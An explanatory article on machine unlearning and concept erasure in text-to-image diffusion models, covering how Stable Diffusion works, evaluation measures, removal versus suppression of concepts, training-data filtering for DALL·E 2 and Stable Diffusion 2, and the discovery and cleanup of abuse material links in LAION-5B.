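# Machine unlearning in diffusion image generators: its limits, and whether erasure makes models safer and closer to what people want

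## How text-to-image diffusion models work, and where unlearning came from

Machine unlearning means removing part of what a trained machine-learning model has learned. In image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, the term covers two tasks. Concept erasure changes a generator, or how it is run, so that it stops producing a named kind of content, such as nudity, a cartoon character or a painter's style. Data unlearning removes the influence of particular training images, such as photographs of a person who has asked for their deletion. The usual motives are safety, compliance with copyright law, and bringing what generators produce closer to what users and society want.

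Most published experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many later generators have a different internal design, so results on this model don't automatically apply to them. It is still useful to start with how this model works, because nearly every erasure method acts on one identifiable part of its image-generation process.

### From noise to picture

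A diffusion model starts from an image of pure random noise and removes the noise in small steps until a picture is left. The network that does this, the denoiser, gets its ability from a simple exercise, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, put into the form that later systems follow. Training takes an image, picks one of 1,000 noise levels at random and mixes in that amount of noise. The network predicts the noise, and training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error of the prediction. The mixture at level t is

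x_t = √a_t × image + √(1 − a_t) × noise

where a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. With the settings of Ho and colleagues, the weights at level 500 come to about 0.28 for the image and 0.96 for the noise, and at level 1,000 the image's weight is below 0.01. One network, with one set of parameters, handles all 1,000 levels and receives t as an extra input.

To generate an image, the program starts with noise and repeatedly uses the same network to predict the noise and subtract part of it. It doesn't look up any training images at this stage, so everything in the picture must come from the starting noise, the prompt and the parameters.

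Denoising full-size pictures is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore first trained two separate networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers (the "latent") and a decoder that turns the grid back into an image. The denoiser works only on the grid. Stable Diffusion has the same design. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by two of the model's developers, the encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position. A 512 by 512 pixel picture, which holds 786,432 colour values, becomes a grid of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers.

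Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* gives the settings for one complete run. The prompt is "A watercolor painting of an otter", and the run takes 30 steps because faster sampling procedures make 1,000 unnecessary. A seed of 32 fixes the random starting grid, so anyone who repeats the run gets the same picture. First, the text encoder turns the prompt into the text embedding, a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. The denoiser then passes over the grid 30 times, using the embedding as an input each time. Finally, the decoder converts the finished grid into a picture in a single pass.

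The text encoder in Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained separately to match images with captions. Rombach and colleagues had trained their text encoder together with the denoiser, but Stable Diffusion keeps CLIP's encoder fixed. When Stable Diffusion draws an otter, one network represents the word and another renders the animal, and changing either network does not change the other.

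### How the words steer the picture

The embedding reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. At each of these layers, every position in the image grid produces a query, a short list of numbers computed from the picture so far. Every word in the prompt produces a key and a value, computed from the text embedding. The layer compares queries with keys to get a table of weights,

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

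where d is the length of each query, and softmax is a function that makes the weights at each position positive and makes them sum to 1. The output at a position is the average of the words' values under those weights. If a position gives "otter" a weight of 0.7 and "watercolor" 0.2, the value of "otter" dominates what happens there. The matrices that compute keys and values are the gate through which every word passes, and many erasure methods edit those matrices for that reason.

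Each word thus has a map of where it acts in the picture. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) plotted these maps for Google's Imagen and found that pixels of a bear had high weights for the word "bear". They also found that the picture's layout settles in the early steps.

Cross-attention alone tends to follow a prompt too loosely, so nearly all systems add classifier-free guidance, a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the procedure now and then blanks out the caption (10 per cent of the time in the last stage of training for Stable Diffusion 1.4), so that one network can predict the noise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation the program asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

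guided prediction = unprompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

For a single value in the grid, which can be thought of as a pixel, suppose the unprompted prediction is 0.2, the prompted one is 0.5, and w is 7.5, the setting in the notebook and in CompVis' sample code. The guided prediction is then 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45, far above both. With w = 1 the result would be the prompted value, 0.5, and with w = 0 the prompt would have no effect. Ho and Salimans write the rule with a weight that is lower by one, so 7.5 here is 6.5 in their notation. They found that stronger guidance gives better individual images but less variety among them.

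Because the formula multiplies the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, a small trace of a concept left in the denoiser after erasure can still have a large effect on the picture. Suppose a method lowers the prompted prediction for an unwanted concept from 0.5 to 0.25, close to the unprompted 0.2. Guidance multiplies the remaining difference of 0.05 by 7.5 and adds it to 0.2. The result is 0.575, which is higher than the prompted prediction was before erasure and guidance.

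### Why a concept cannot be deleted like a record

Stable Diffusion's denoiser has about 860 million parameters and its text encoder another 123 million, and nobody can identify which ones store the concept "otter". In a database, by contrast, an administrator can delete a customer's row without changing the others. During training, each update slightly changes parameters throughout the denoiser. CompVis computed each update from a batch of 2,048 images, so each photograph's effect is combined with those of 2,047 others. The same parameters are used for every noise level and every subject.

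Even the cross-attention maps, which link words to places in the image, do not separate concepts cleanly. Hertz and colleagues took the maps from a picture of a bicycle and imposed them on a prompt that asked for a car instead. When they did this at every step, Imagen still drew a bicycle. *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024) reports a related finding in Stable Diffusion: a classifier trained only on the maps could identify the colour or the animal with high accuracy. The model's concept of a bicycle is evidently spread across the word's values, the maps and the layers that turn both into shapes.

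This obstacle to erasure is a matter of degree. In their survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) accept that learned knowledge in these models is usually distributed and hard to trace to single training images. They also note that erasure methods assume concepts are at least partly separable inside the network, and cite some evidence for this, such as the tendency of different concepts' embeddings to occupy different regions. The assumption is more plausible for some targets than for others. A trademarked character has a name and a fixed appearance, while nudity shares skin, posture and anatomy with swimmers, statues and medical drawings, all of which a user may legitimately want.

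### Fine-tuning and add-on adapters

Nobody can cut a concept out of a finished model directly, so the most common way to change the model is to train it further. Fine-tuning starts from the existing parameters and continues training on a small set of images, reducing either the same kind of error as before or a new one chosen for the purpose. It takes far less computation than the original training. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was also made by continued training, though on a much larger scale than "fine-tuning" usually implies. CompVis took version 1.2 and trained it for 225,000 more steps on images that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive. Because different subjects share the same parameters, an update that fits the new images can also disturb how the model draws subjects those images don't contain. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion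 Models*, list overfitting and unintended damage among the risks of fine-tuning.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. If W is a layer's weight matrix, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, while a B with four columns and an A with four rows have 8,000 in total. The resulting file is small enough to share easily, and a user can apply the addition, adjust its strength, or remove it.

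A developer can deliver an erasure as an adapter. If the model's weights are open, though, users can detach the adapter and recover the original model, unless the developer has merged the adapter into the weights and published only the merged version. Users can also train their own adapters to teach a model a face, character or style from a handful of pictures, even if someone has erased it from the model.

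### From deletion requests to concept erasure

Research on unlearning began with privacy, and with models other than diffusion models. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. An organisation that deletes a person's record from its files still has any model trained on it, and researchers asked how to remove the record's influence from the model too.

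The certain way to remove data's influence from a model is to retrain it without that data. For a large image generator, this takes so much computing that a company could hardly do it for every request. CompVis put the training of Stable Diffusion's first version at 150,000 processor-hours, or about 24 days if all 256 processors ran at once. One early proposal, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), reduced the work by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' predictions by vote. A deletion request then means retraining only the model whose part held the data. This suits classifiers, which sort items such as customers or photographs into categories. But the developer must divide the data before training, and it is much less obvious how to produce a picture by vote. Other researchers settled for approximate methods, which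 adjust the finished model until it behaves much like one that never had the data.

In 2023 unlearning research turned to image generators. Stable Diffusion's model card gives two of the reasons. The model's training set, LAION-5B, contained adult material, which the developers said made the model unfit for use in products without further safety measures. They had also taken no additional steps to remove duplicate images, and they observed some memorisation, the near-exact reproduction of training pictures, among images that occurred more than once. The existing remedy was to filter the output, but Xie and colleagues note that users can get around filters. Kim and Qi's main table lists 26 erasure methods, 14 from 2023 and 12 from 2024. These methods fine-tune the model, calculate new weights directly, or intervene while the model runs.

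A privacy request concerns particular files, while a request to erase nudity concerns a category that the model may have learned from many images and could perhaps reassemble from images of other things. Xie and colleagues therefore consider the two tasks fundamentally different and use "unlearning" only for the first. Much of the literature uses the word for both. In most papers on making a model "unlearn" a style, the researchers change what the model draws but make no claim about which training images still influence it.

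### The usual measures

Researchers score an erasure mostly with three automatic measures. One is the residual rate. Researchers generate pictures from prompts that ask for the target concept, then report the share in which a detector still finds it. Kim and Qi call this the "erasure success rate", which is confusing because a lower figure means a better erasure. For objects, the prompts are usually "a photo of" followed by the object's name. For nudity and other unsafe content, many papers use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts from real users.

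The residual rate is only as accurate as the detector used to measure it. If the detector raises no false alarms but misses one real case in five, 80 flagged pictures in 1,000 mean a true rate of 10 per cent rather than 8. A smear of colour also counts as a successful erasure, because the detector finds no target in it. The rate covers only the prompts in the test. A user who describes the concept in other words, or who uses a computer to search for a string of characters that brings it back, may get a very different rate from the same model.

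CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The CLIP model turns the picture and the text each into a list of numbers, and the score is higher when the angle between the two lists is smaller. If the score falls on prompts unrelated to the target, this suggests that the erasure has done damage elsewhere. But the score reflects the general subject better than the details, so a picture with the right objects in the wrong arrangement can still score well. Stable Diffusion also takes its text encoder from CLIP, so an error in how CLIP encodes a prompt may affect both the picture and its score.

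FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network reduces each picture to a list of features, and the measure compares the averages (m) and the covariances (C) of the features in the two sets:

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. The score depends heavily on the choice of real pictures. Ho and colleagues scored the same model at 3.17 against its training images and at 5.24 against test images from the same collection. The score also changes with the guidance strength w, so a comparison of a model before and after erasure is fair only if both runs use the same w and reference set.

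FID ignores the prompts, so a model that drew excellent cats when asked for dogs, and excellent dogs when asked for cats, could keep its score. The averaging is a bigger problem for erasure. Papers usually compute FID and CLIP score on prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, so a model could lose the style of every painter who resembles Van Gogh with hardly any change in either score. Kim and Qi give nearly the same example, the effect of erasing Van Gogh on other Impressionists, when they call the wider effects of erasure under-studied.

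## Stating what is to be removed and what would count as removed

Before anyone can test a model against the requirement "no Spider-Man", a developer must decide which pictures count as Spider-Man, whether to change what the model contains or only what it produces, and how many failures to accept. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for these decisions, with Spider-Man as one of its main examples. It was written by a group that includes specialists in machine learning, law and policy.

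### Three kinds of target

Cooper and colleagues sort targets by how directly they appear in the training data. Observed information is data that the training process uses, such as one photograph or every photograph from one website. Latent information is absent from the data, but a user can get it out of the trained model. If a language model's training texts state that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model may produce the sentence "Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday." Similarly, an image generator could produce a picture of Spider-Man on a camel when no training image shows him on one. Higher-order concepts are combinations of observed and latent information that form a coherent whole, such as Spider-Man, Cubism or "person".

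The authors admit that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary. The distinction that matters to a developer is between observed information and the other two. Developers can search a training set for a photograph and delete it before training, but no single file there is the concept of Spider-Man.

### Removal and suppression

Removal takes information out of the model's parameters, while suppression keeps content out of its outputs, whether or not the information remains in the parameters. A developer can remove a photograph's influence by deleting it from the training data and training a new model. Fine-tuning the finished model, or putting a filter between the model and its users, can suppress a character. According to Cooper and colleagues, most "unlearning" methods for generative AI are suppression, and have more in common with the additional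 training developers use to steer a model's behaviour than with removal.

Removal and suppression are easy to confuse, and the paper lists five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. One is that suppression can't replace removal. If a law required a company to delete a particular photograph from its training data, the company probably wouldn't comply just by stopping its model from showing the photograph. Removal can't replace suppression either, because a model trained without certain pictures may still produce similar ones.

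A further mismatch is between a model and its outputs. Researchers usually judge an erasure by prompting the model, but the result also depends on what the user puts into the prompt. Someone who describes a red and blue suit with a web pattern and a white-eyed mask has supplied part of what the developer took out. Outputs also differ from their uses, since a generated portrait may be harmless until someone attaches it to a fake profile. Both removal and suppression can also affect material that the developer meant to keep.

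The point about later uses applies equally to cameras and drawing software, so it limits what a developer can promise but is hardly a defect of erasure. The other four points directly affect how a developer should word and test a target.

### Retraining as the standard for training images

When the target is a set of training images, success has a clear meaning: the model should be like one that the developer had trained from scratch without those images. Many researchers call this retrained model the "gold standard". Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a formal version from earlier work. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the images, so retraining several times gives slightly different parameters each time. The definition therefore compares probabilities. For every set R of possible parameter values,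 it requires

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. The numbers ε and δ set how much difference is tolerable. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and retraining gives parameters in some set R 10 per cent of the time. The unlearning method must then give parameters in R between about 8.1 and 12.1 per cent of the time.

Nobody can check this for every possible R in a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, and even one retraining run is expensive. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) concede both difficulties for language models in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, but they still ask researchers who claim to have unlearned data to compare their model with a retrained one or with a clearly stated substitute.

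The standard also requires less than many people would expect. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still do well on the deleted examples because it has learned enough from similar ones. In that case, the unlearned model should do well on them too. Suppose a generator reproduces a photograph in 30 per cent of attempts, and models retrained without it do so in 1 per cent. Training on that photograph accounts for the 29-point difference, which unlearning should eliminate. If both figures were 1 per cent, the developer might have nothing to change. So if a film studio had one still of Spider-Man deleted from a collection of thousands, the developer could meet the standard while users went on generating Spider-Man as before.

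### Why a concept has no such standard

Triantafillou and colleagues propose extending the standard to concepts. The reference would be a model retrained without any example of the concept, including examples the developer never listed. They call this task "unlearning" and call deleting particular examples "untraining". Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "unlearning" for deleting particular examples.

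Listing the examples to remove is difficult. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that developers often can't specify the full set, and that for very general abilities, such as detecting edges, there may be no natural set to specify. Spider-Man falls somewhere in between. If the developer deletes only the copyrighted artwork, pictures of people in Halloween costumes may remain. Cooper and colleagues give the example of deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, which would remove Spider-Man but also much of what the generator is for. Each choice leads to a different retrained model and so to a different standard of success. Someone therefore has to decide what the concept includes before retraining can provide a standard for its removal.

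Unlearning methods can also fail when the list of what to remove is incomplete. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete list of bad examples failed badly when researchers supplied only some of them. In concept erasure, the developer often starts with only a keyword. Pham and Bui (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue that a keyword marks a visual concept's boundary poorly, because people can describe the concept in other words and because it overlaps with related concepts. Erasure based on a keyword alone is therefore easy to get around and damages those related concepts. Pham and Bui instead use a set of prompts that place the concept in varied contexts.

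Most researchers have no retrained model to compare with. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), which tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, notes that earlier studies treated the original model's pictures as the correct ones. It describes a retrained model as preferable but too expensive to produce. It also reports that the original model's pictures of the robot R2-D2 didn't match the prompt, so the model was an unreliable guide to correct output even before any erasure. Comparing an edited model with the original shows what the edit changed, but it can't show what a model trained without the concept would have produced.

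### Whether a model can draw a character missing from its training data

Cooper and colleagues have a deeper objection to using retraining as the standard for removing characters. Generators are useful because they combine patterns from many images into pictures unlike any one of them. A character is also a combination of features, most of which appear in other images, so a model trained without images of the character might still be able to draw it.

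Their evidence comes from CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training set contains no unlicensed copies of copyrighted Mickey Mouse pictures, but when prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model produced a figure that they think a court could find substantially similar to the character.

This example supports a narrower claim than the argument needs. CommonCanvas acknowledges that its training set included licensed personal photographs in which Mickey Mouse appears, such as some from Disney World. The example therefore shows that deleting the official pictures is not enough to stop a model from drawing him, but not that a model can draw him when no training image contains him. A single picture is also little evidence of how often the model succeeds.

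The stronger claim is more plausible for some prompts than for others. If the user describes the costume in detail, the model only has to combine the features in the prompt, but if the user gives only the name, the model has to get the appearance from somewhere else. A developer who retrained only Stable Diffusion's denoiser would leave intact whatever its CLIP text encoder had learned about the name. That information might lead the denoiser to draw some sort of superhero, though it's much less clear that the denoiser would draw the right mask and web pattern. To settle this, researchers could train two generators that differed only in whether their data included pictures of the costume, then give both the same prompts, some with the name and some with a description.

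Cooper and colleagues claim only that removal can't guarantee the absence of similar outputs, and they allow that it may make such outputs less likely. A guarantee is very hard to meet for any system that starts from random noise. For most purposes, it is more useful to ask how much less likely the output becomes.

### When removal is necessary and when suppression is enough

Illegal training material is an exception to the general preference for controlling outputs. Cooper and colleagues give child sexual abuse material as the main example. Training on such images is itself forbidden, so blocking outputs alone would not address the offence, and removal may be necessary. The developer also needs to suppress outputs, because a model could still produce new abusive images by combining other training data with a user's prompt.

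Some privacy complaints also require removal. If a person objects that a company trained on their photograph without consent, hiding the photograph from users does not address the complaint.

For many other purposes, suppression may be enough. Cooper and colleagues write that in many cases it "is what interested parties really care about". They cite a 2019 ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union on the right to be forgotten. The court required Google to hide certain results from people in the member states who searched for a person's name, but didn't necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. Similarly, a company that wants its customers to stop generating a cartoon character has little reason to care what the parameters contain if the pictures never reach anyone.

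Suppression can even depend on keeping the information. An output filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block him, and its developers probably trained it on pictures of him. Even if the company removed him from the generator, it could hardly remove him from the whole system while it relied on that filter.

Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression matters and object only to calling it deletion. Suppose a language model has learned general mathematics from a set of examples. If its developer only blocks those examples from the outputs, the model can still solve new problems, but a model retrained without them could not. Whether that difference matters depends on what access users have to the model. The operator of a hosted service controls both the prompts and the outputs, but users of an open-weight model can remove any filter and search the parameters for whatever remains.

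### A specification for Spider-Man

Suppose a company runs a public image service and has no licence for Spider-Man. It is concerned with the pictures customers receive, so its aim is suppression, and it should use that word in anything it publishes. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) provides a simple test condition. A recognition program must not find the target in a picture made from any prompt that contains it, but must still find any other concept that a prompt contains.

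The condition leaves the boundary of the target to the recognition program, and a program that gives each picture only one label could classify a street scene as "city" and miss Spider-Man on a rooftop. The company can set the boundary itself by showing pictures to three people and counting a picture as Spider-Man if at least two recognise him from his costume. They would need rulings on the difficult cases in advance, for example:

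| Picture | Counts as Spider-Man? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The costumed figure, from a prompt without his name | Yes | The customer receives the same picture |
| Fan art in an unusual drawing style | Yes | The character is still recognisable |
| A child in a full Halloween costume | Yes | Raters can't reliably separate the costume from the character |
| A parody that shows the full costume | Yes | The company can't judge each joke, and accepts the loss of some lawful ones |
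| A parody that borrows only his pose | No | The costume is absent |
| Peter Parker in ordinary clothes | No | He looks like any other young man |
| The name on a newspaper's front page | No | The name alone doesn't show the character |
| A newly invented hero in red and blue | No | Shared colours don't make the same character |

The ruling on parody may block images that copyright law permits. Cooper and colleagues point out that none of the unlearning methods can tell a permitted use from an infringing one. To protect parody, a company would need human review or a looser boundary that would let more ordinary Spider-Man pictures through.

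The retained concepts should include those closest to the target, where damage is most likely, such as spiders, webs, masks, red and blue clothing, comic-book drawing and invented superheroes. The company can run the same prompts and random seeds through the model before and after erasure, and allow the share of recognisable pictures to fall by up to, say, five percentage points. If the original model drew a recognisable spider in 90 of 100 pictures, the edited model would have to do so in at least 85. When a prompt mixes the target with retained concepts, as in "Spider-Man reading in a café", the edited model should still draw the café and the book.

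The developer also has to decide what the model should draw in place of Spider-Man. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) describes two usual choices. The developer can steer the model towards a related "anchor" concept, such as an ordinary cat in place of the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, or towards what the model draws without a prompt. For this service, an invented superhero would be closer to what the customer asked for, but the company would have to check that the model didn't substitute another studio's character.

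The last item is the highest residual rate that would pass. Suppose the company accepts Spider-Man in at most 1 per cent of the pictures that reach customers who ask for him, and tests this by generating one picture for each of 1,000 prompts. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, it can allow at most four failures. Ten would be too many, because a system with a true rate above 1 per cent could easily produce ten or fewer by luck. If the company replaces human raters with a detector that misses one case in five, it can allow only three detected failures. The test also needs prompts with varied wording. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) uses 10,000 prompts per concept, on the ground that a small set can't cover the many ways to describe one.

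A rate of 1 per cent might suit a hosted service, where the operator can notice a customer who keeps trying and block the account. If the company released the weights, the same rate would offer little protection, because someone who generated 100 pictures at home would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one picture of Spider-Man. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent would require a rate of about 0.05 per cent per picture, and to confirm that rate the company would need about 6,000 test pictures without a failure.

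Even that calculation assumes ordinary prompts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) reports that one editing method, tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, had an average residual rate of 4.4 per cent with ordinary prompts and 71.2 per cent when the researchers searched for an input that would bring the concept back. For an open-weight release, the specification would have to apply its limit to such searches too, and state how much computation the testers must use.

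## Removing material from the training data

A developer who wants a model that can't draw nudity can delete the nude pictures from the training set and train on the rest. This method, called data filtering, is the most direct form of removal because the model never trains on the deleted images. But the developer has to decide what to delete before training starts, and the training sets hold hundreds of millions or billions of images, too many for people to sort by hand. A classifier has to do most of the sorting, and each of its mistakes either leaves an unwanted image in the set or removes a harmless one.

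### Building a filter and setting its threshold

OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator it launched in 2022, to remove graphic violence and sexual content. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, staff wrote a specification for each category, gathered a few hundred pictures that did and did not fit it, and trained a classifier on them. They then improved the classifier in rounds by asking people to label the pictures it was likely to get wrong.

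To find harmless pictures that the classifier wrongly flagged, OpenAI set it to flag almost anything suspicious and had people label the results, which were mostly harmless. This couldn't reveal the bad pictures that the classifier missed. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different portions of the labelled data and noted which known bad pictures they tended to overlook. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking pictures, which people also labelled.

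The finished classifier gives each picture a score, and the developer discards every picture that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose a set of one million pictures contains 10,000 sexual ones. With invented but plausible error rates, a strict and a loose threshold might compare like this:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual pictures discarded | 9,900 (99%) | 8,000 (80%) |
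| Sexual pictures left in | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmless pictures discarded | 39,600 (4%) | 4,950 (0.5%) |

The strict threshold leaves a twentieth as many sexual pictures in the set, but four out of five of the pictures it discards are harmless. Harmless pictures are so much more common that wrongly discarding even a small fraction of them removes a large number.

OpenAI chose a strict threshold for its filters, which discarded about 5 per cent of the dataset. Most of those pictures broke none of its rules. The company reasoned that it could teach a model more later by fine-tuning, but that making a model forget something is much harder.

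To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of its earlier image generator GLIDE with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and less graphic images when asked for such content. The post gives no rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### How the filters reduced the number of women

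Filtering also had a side effect. For the prompt "a ceo", OpenAI's unfiltered model generated more images of men than of women. The filtered model generated men almost exclusively, although OpenAI had not meant to filter out women or chief executives.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifier may have been more likely to flag pictures of women. To measure the effect, the company counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14 per cent less frequent and "man" 6 per cent.

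Those figures describe the training captions, not the model's pictures. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50 per cent of the total to about 48. A change that small seems unlikely to turn a mixed set of chief executives into an almost entirely male one. The losses may have been much heavier in some kinds of picture than the overall count suggests, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance when it generated images.

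OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence during training. Its post uses the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If the filter removes 75 per cent of the dogs but only 50 per cent of the cats, the remaining set is two-thirds cats. Doubling the training error for every dog picture has the same effect as including each one twice, and restores the balance.

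In a real dataset nobody knows in advance which groups the filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained a second classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered sets, and had it estimate which set each picture came from. The weight of a picture is

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

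This second classifier must not be too accurate. A perfect one would learn exactly which pictures the filter lets through. Since every surviving picture has passed the filter, they would all get the same weight and the imbalance would remain. OpenAI used a deliberately simple classifier that could recognise only broad categories. A classifier that could only distinguish cats from dogs would give cats a weight of 0.75 and dogs a weight of 1.5, the required ratio of two to one.

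After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its pictures came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown the bias. In the weighted captions, the reductions of 14 and 6 per cent shrank to 1 and −1 per cent, where the minus sign means a slight increase. (The post swaps the order of "man" and "woman" at this point, so it isn't certain which figure belongs to which word.)

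By design, the correction only brought the model back to the bias of the original data, in which chief executives were already mostly men. Weights also cannot replace pictures that the filter has deleted. If it had removed every photograph of women swimming, extra weight on the remaining pictures of women would not teach the model what a woman swimming looks like. For the next version, OpenAI made its filters less selective, which gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

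### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its users' complaints

Stability AI, the London company that took over development of Stable Diffusion, also changed course publicly within a few weeks. It released version 2.0 in November 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says the company took a subset of LAION-5B, chosen for attractive pictures, and removed adult content with a detector made by LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset. The detector scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. According to the model card on Microsoft's Azure service, the developers set the threshold at 0.1, so they also discarded pictures that the detector scored as probably safe.

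Users quickly noticed the change. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made it harder to produce sexual content or pictures of celebrities and no longer responded to requests for the style of particular artists, such as the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. The Decoder quoted a moderator of an online community devoted to sexual content, who argued that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw.

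Filtering caused only some of this. Version 2.0 also replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with a new one, OpenCLIP, so a comparison with version 1 mixes the effects of two changes. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the loss of artists' styles came from how the new version encoded its data, and that the company had not filtered out the artists.

Stability AI did blame the filter for making it harder for users to get good pictures of people. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", though pictures of architecture, wildlife and landscapes had improved. A filter for adult content presumably makes most of its mistakes on pictures with people in them, so a very strict one removes many ordinary portraits.

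Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 and fine-tuned version 2.0 on the larger set. The model card gives the new threshold as 0.98, which discards only pictures the detector rates as almost certainly adult. The company said the new filter still removed adult content but had fewer false positives, and that anatomy, hands and art styles improved.

The repair took a few weeks because, as OpenAI had argued, adding to a model by fine-tuning is easy. Since the weights were open, it was easy for everyone else too. Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune the model on sexual content if they wanted it. The filter also didn't fully stop the original model family from producing such content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which Stable Diffusion 2.x still generated sexually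 explicit pictures.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, is an index of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. LAION filtered the index before publishing it, but in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material.

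Thiel relied mainly on hashes in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). A hash is a short code computed from an image file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known illegal images, so researchers can check for matches without looking at the pictures. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to known ones. According to 404 Media, he found 3,226 suspected instances, or about one per 1.8 million entries in the dataset, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) adds that the search covered about 32 million entries and that the researchers thought their count was probably "a significant undercount".

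LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared the index with more than 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, along with Thiel's own list. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. LAION released one edition for general research and a stricter one that uses a threshold of 0.45 on LAION's detector to leave out most adult content. The stricter edition omits 176 million of the original entries, or about 3 per cent.

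LAION and Stanford disagree about the scale of the problem. LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound, since many are probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. This is a reasonable upper bound on links to material that its partners already knew about, but not on all illegal material in the dataset. LAION matched exact file hashes, which change when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, and the hash lists don't cover images that nobody has reported. LAION concludes that the best current filters are not reliable enough to guarantee protection on their own, and recommends that anyone who builds a dataset from the web also use hash lists.

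Cleaning the index did not affect the copies that people had already made. LAION-5B contains only links, so researchers and companies had downloaded the images to their own machines. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean when no central body hosts the data. LAION responded by letting owners of old copies compare them with the new index and delete everything missing from it. The missing entries include tens of millions of harmless links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones are illegal.

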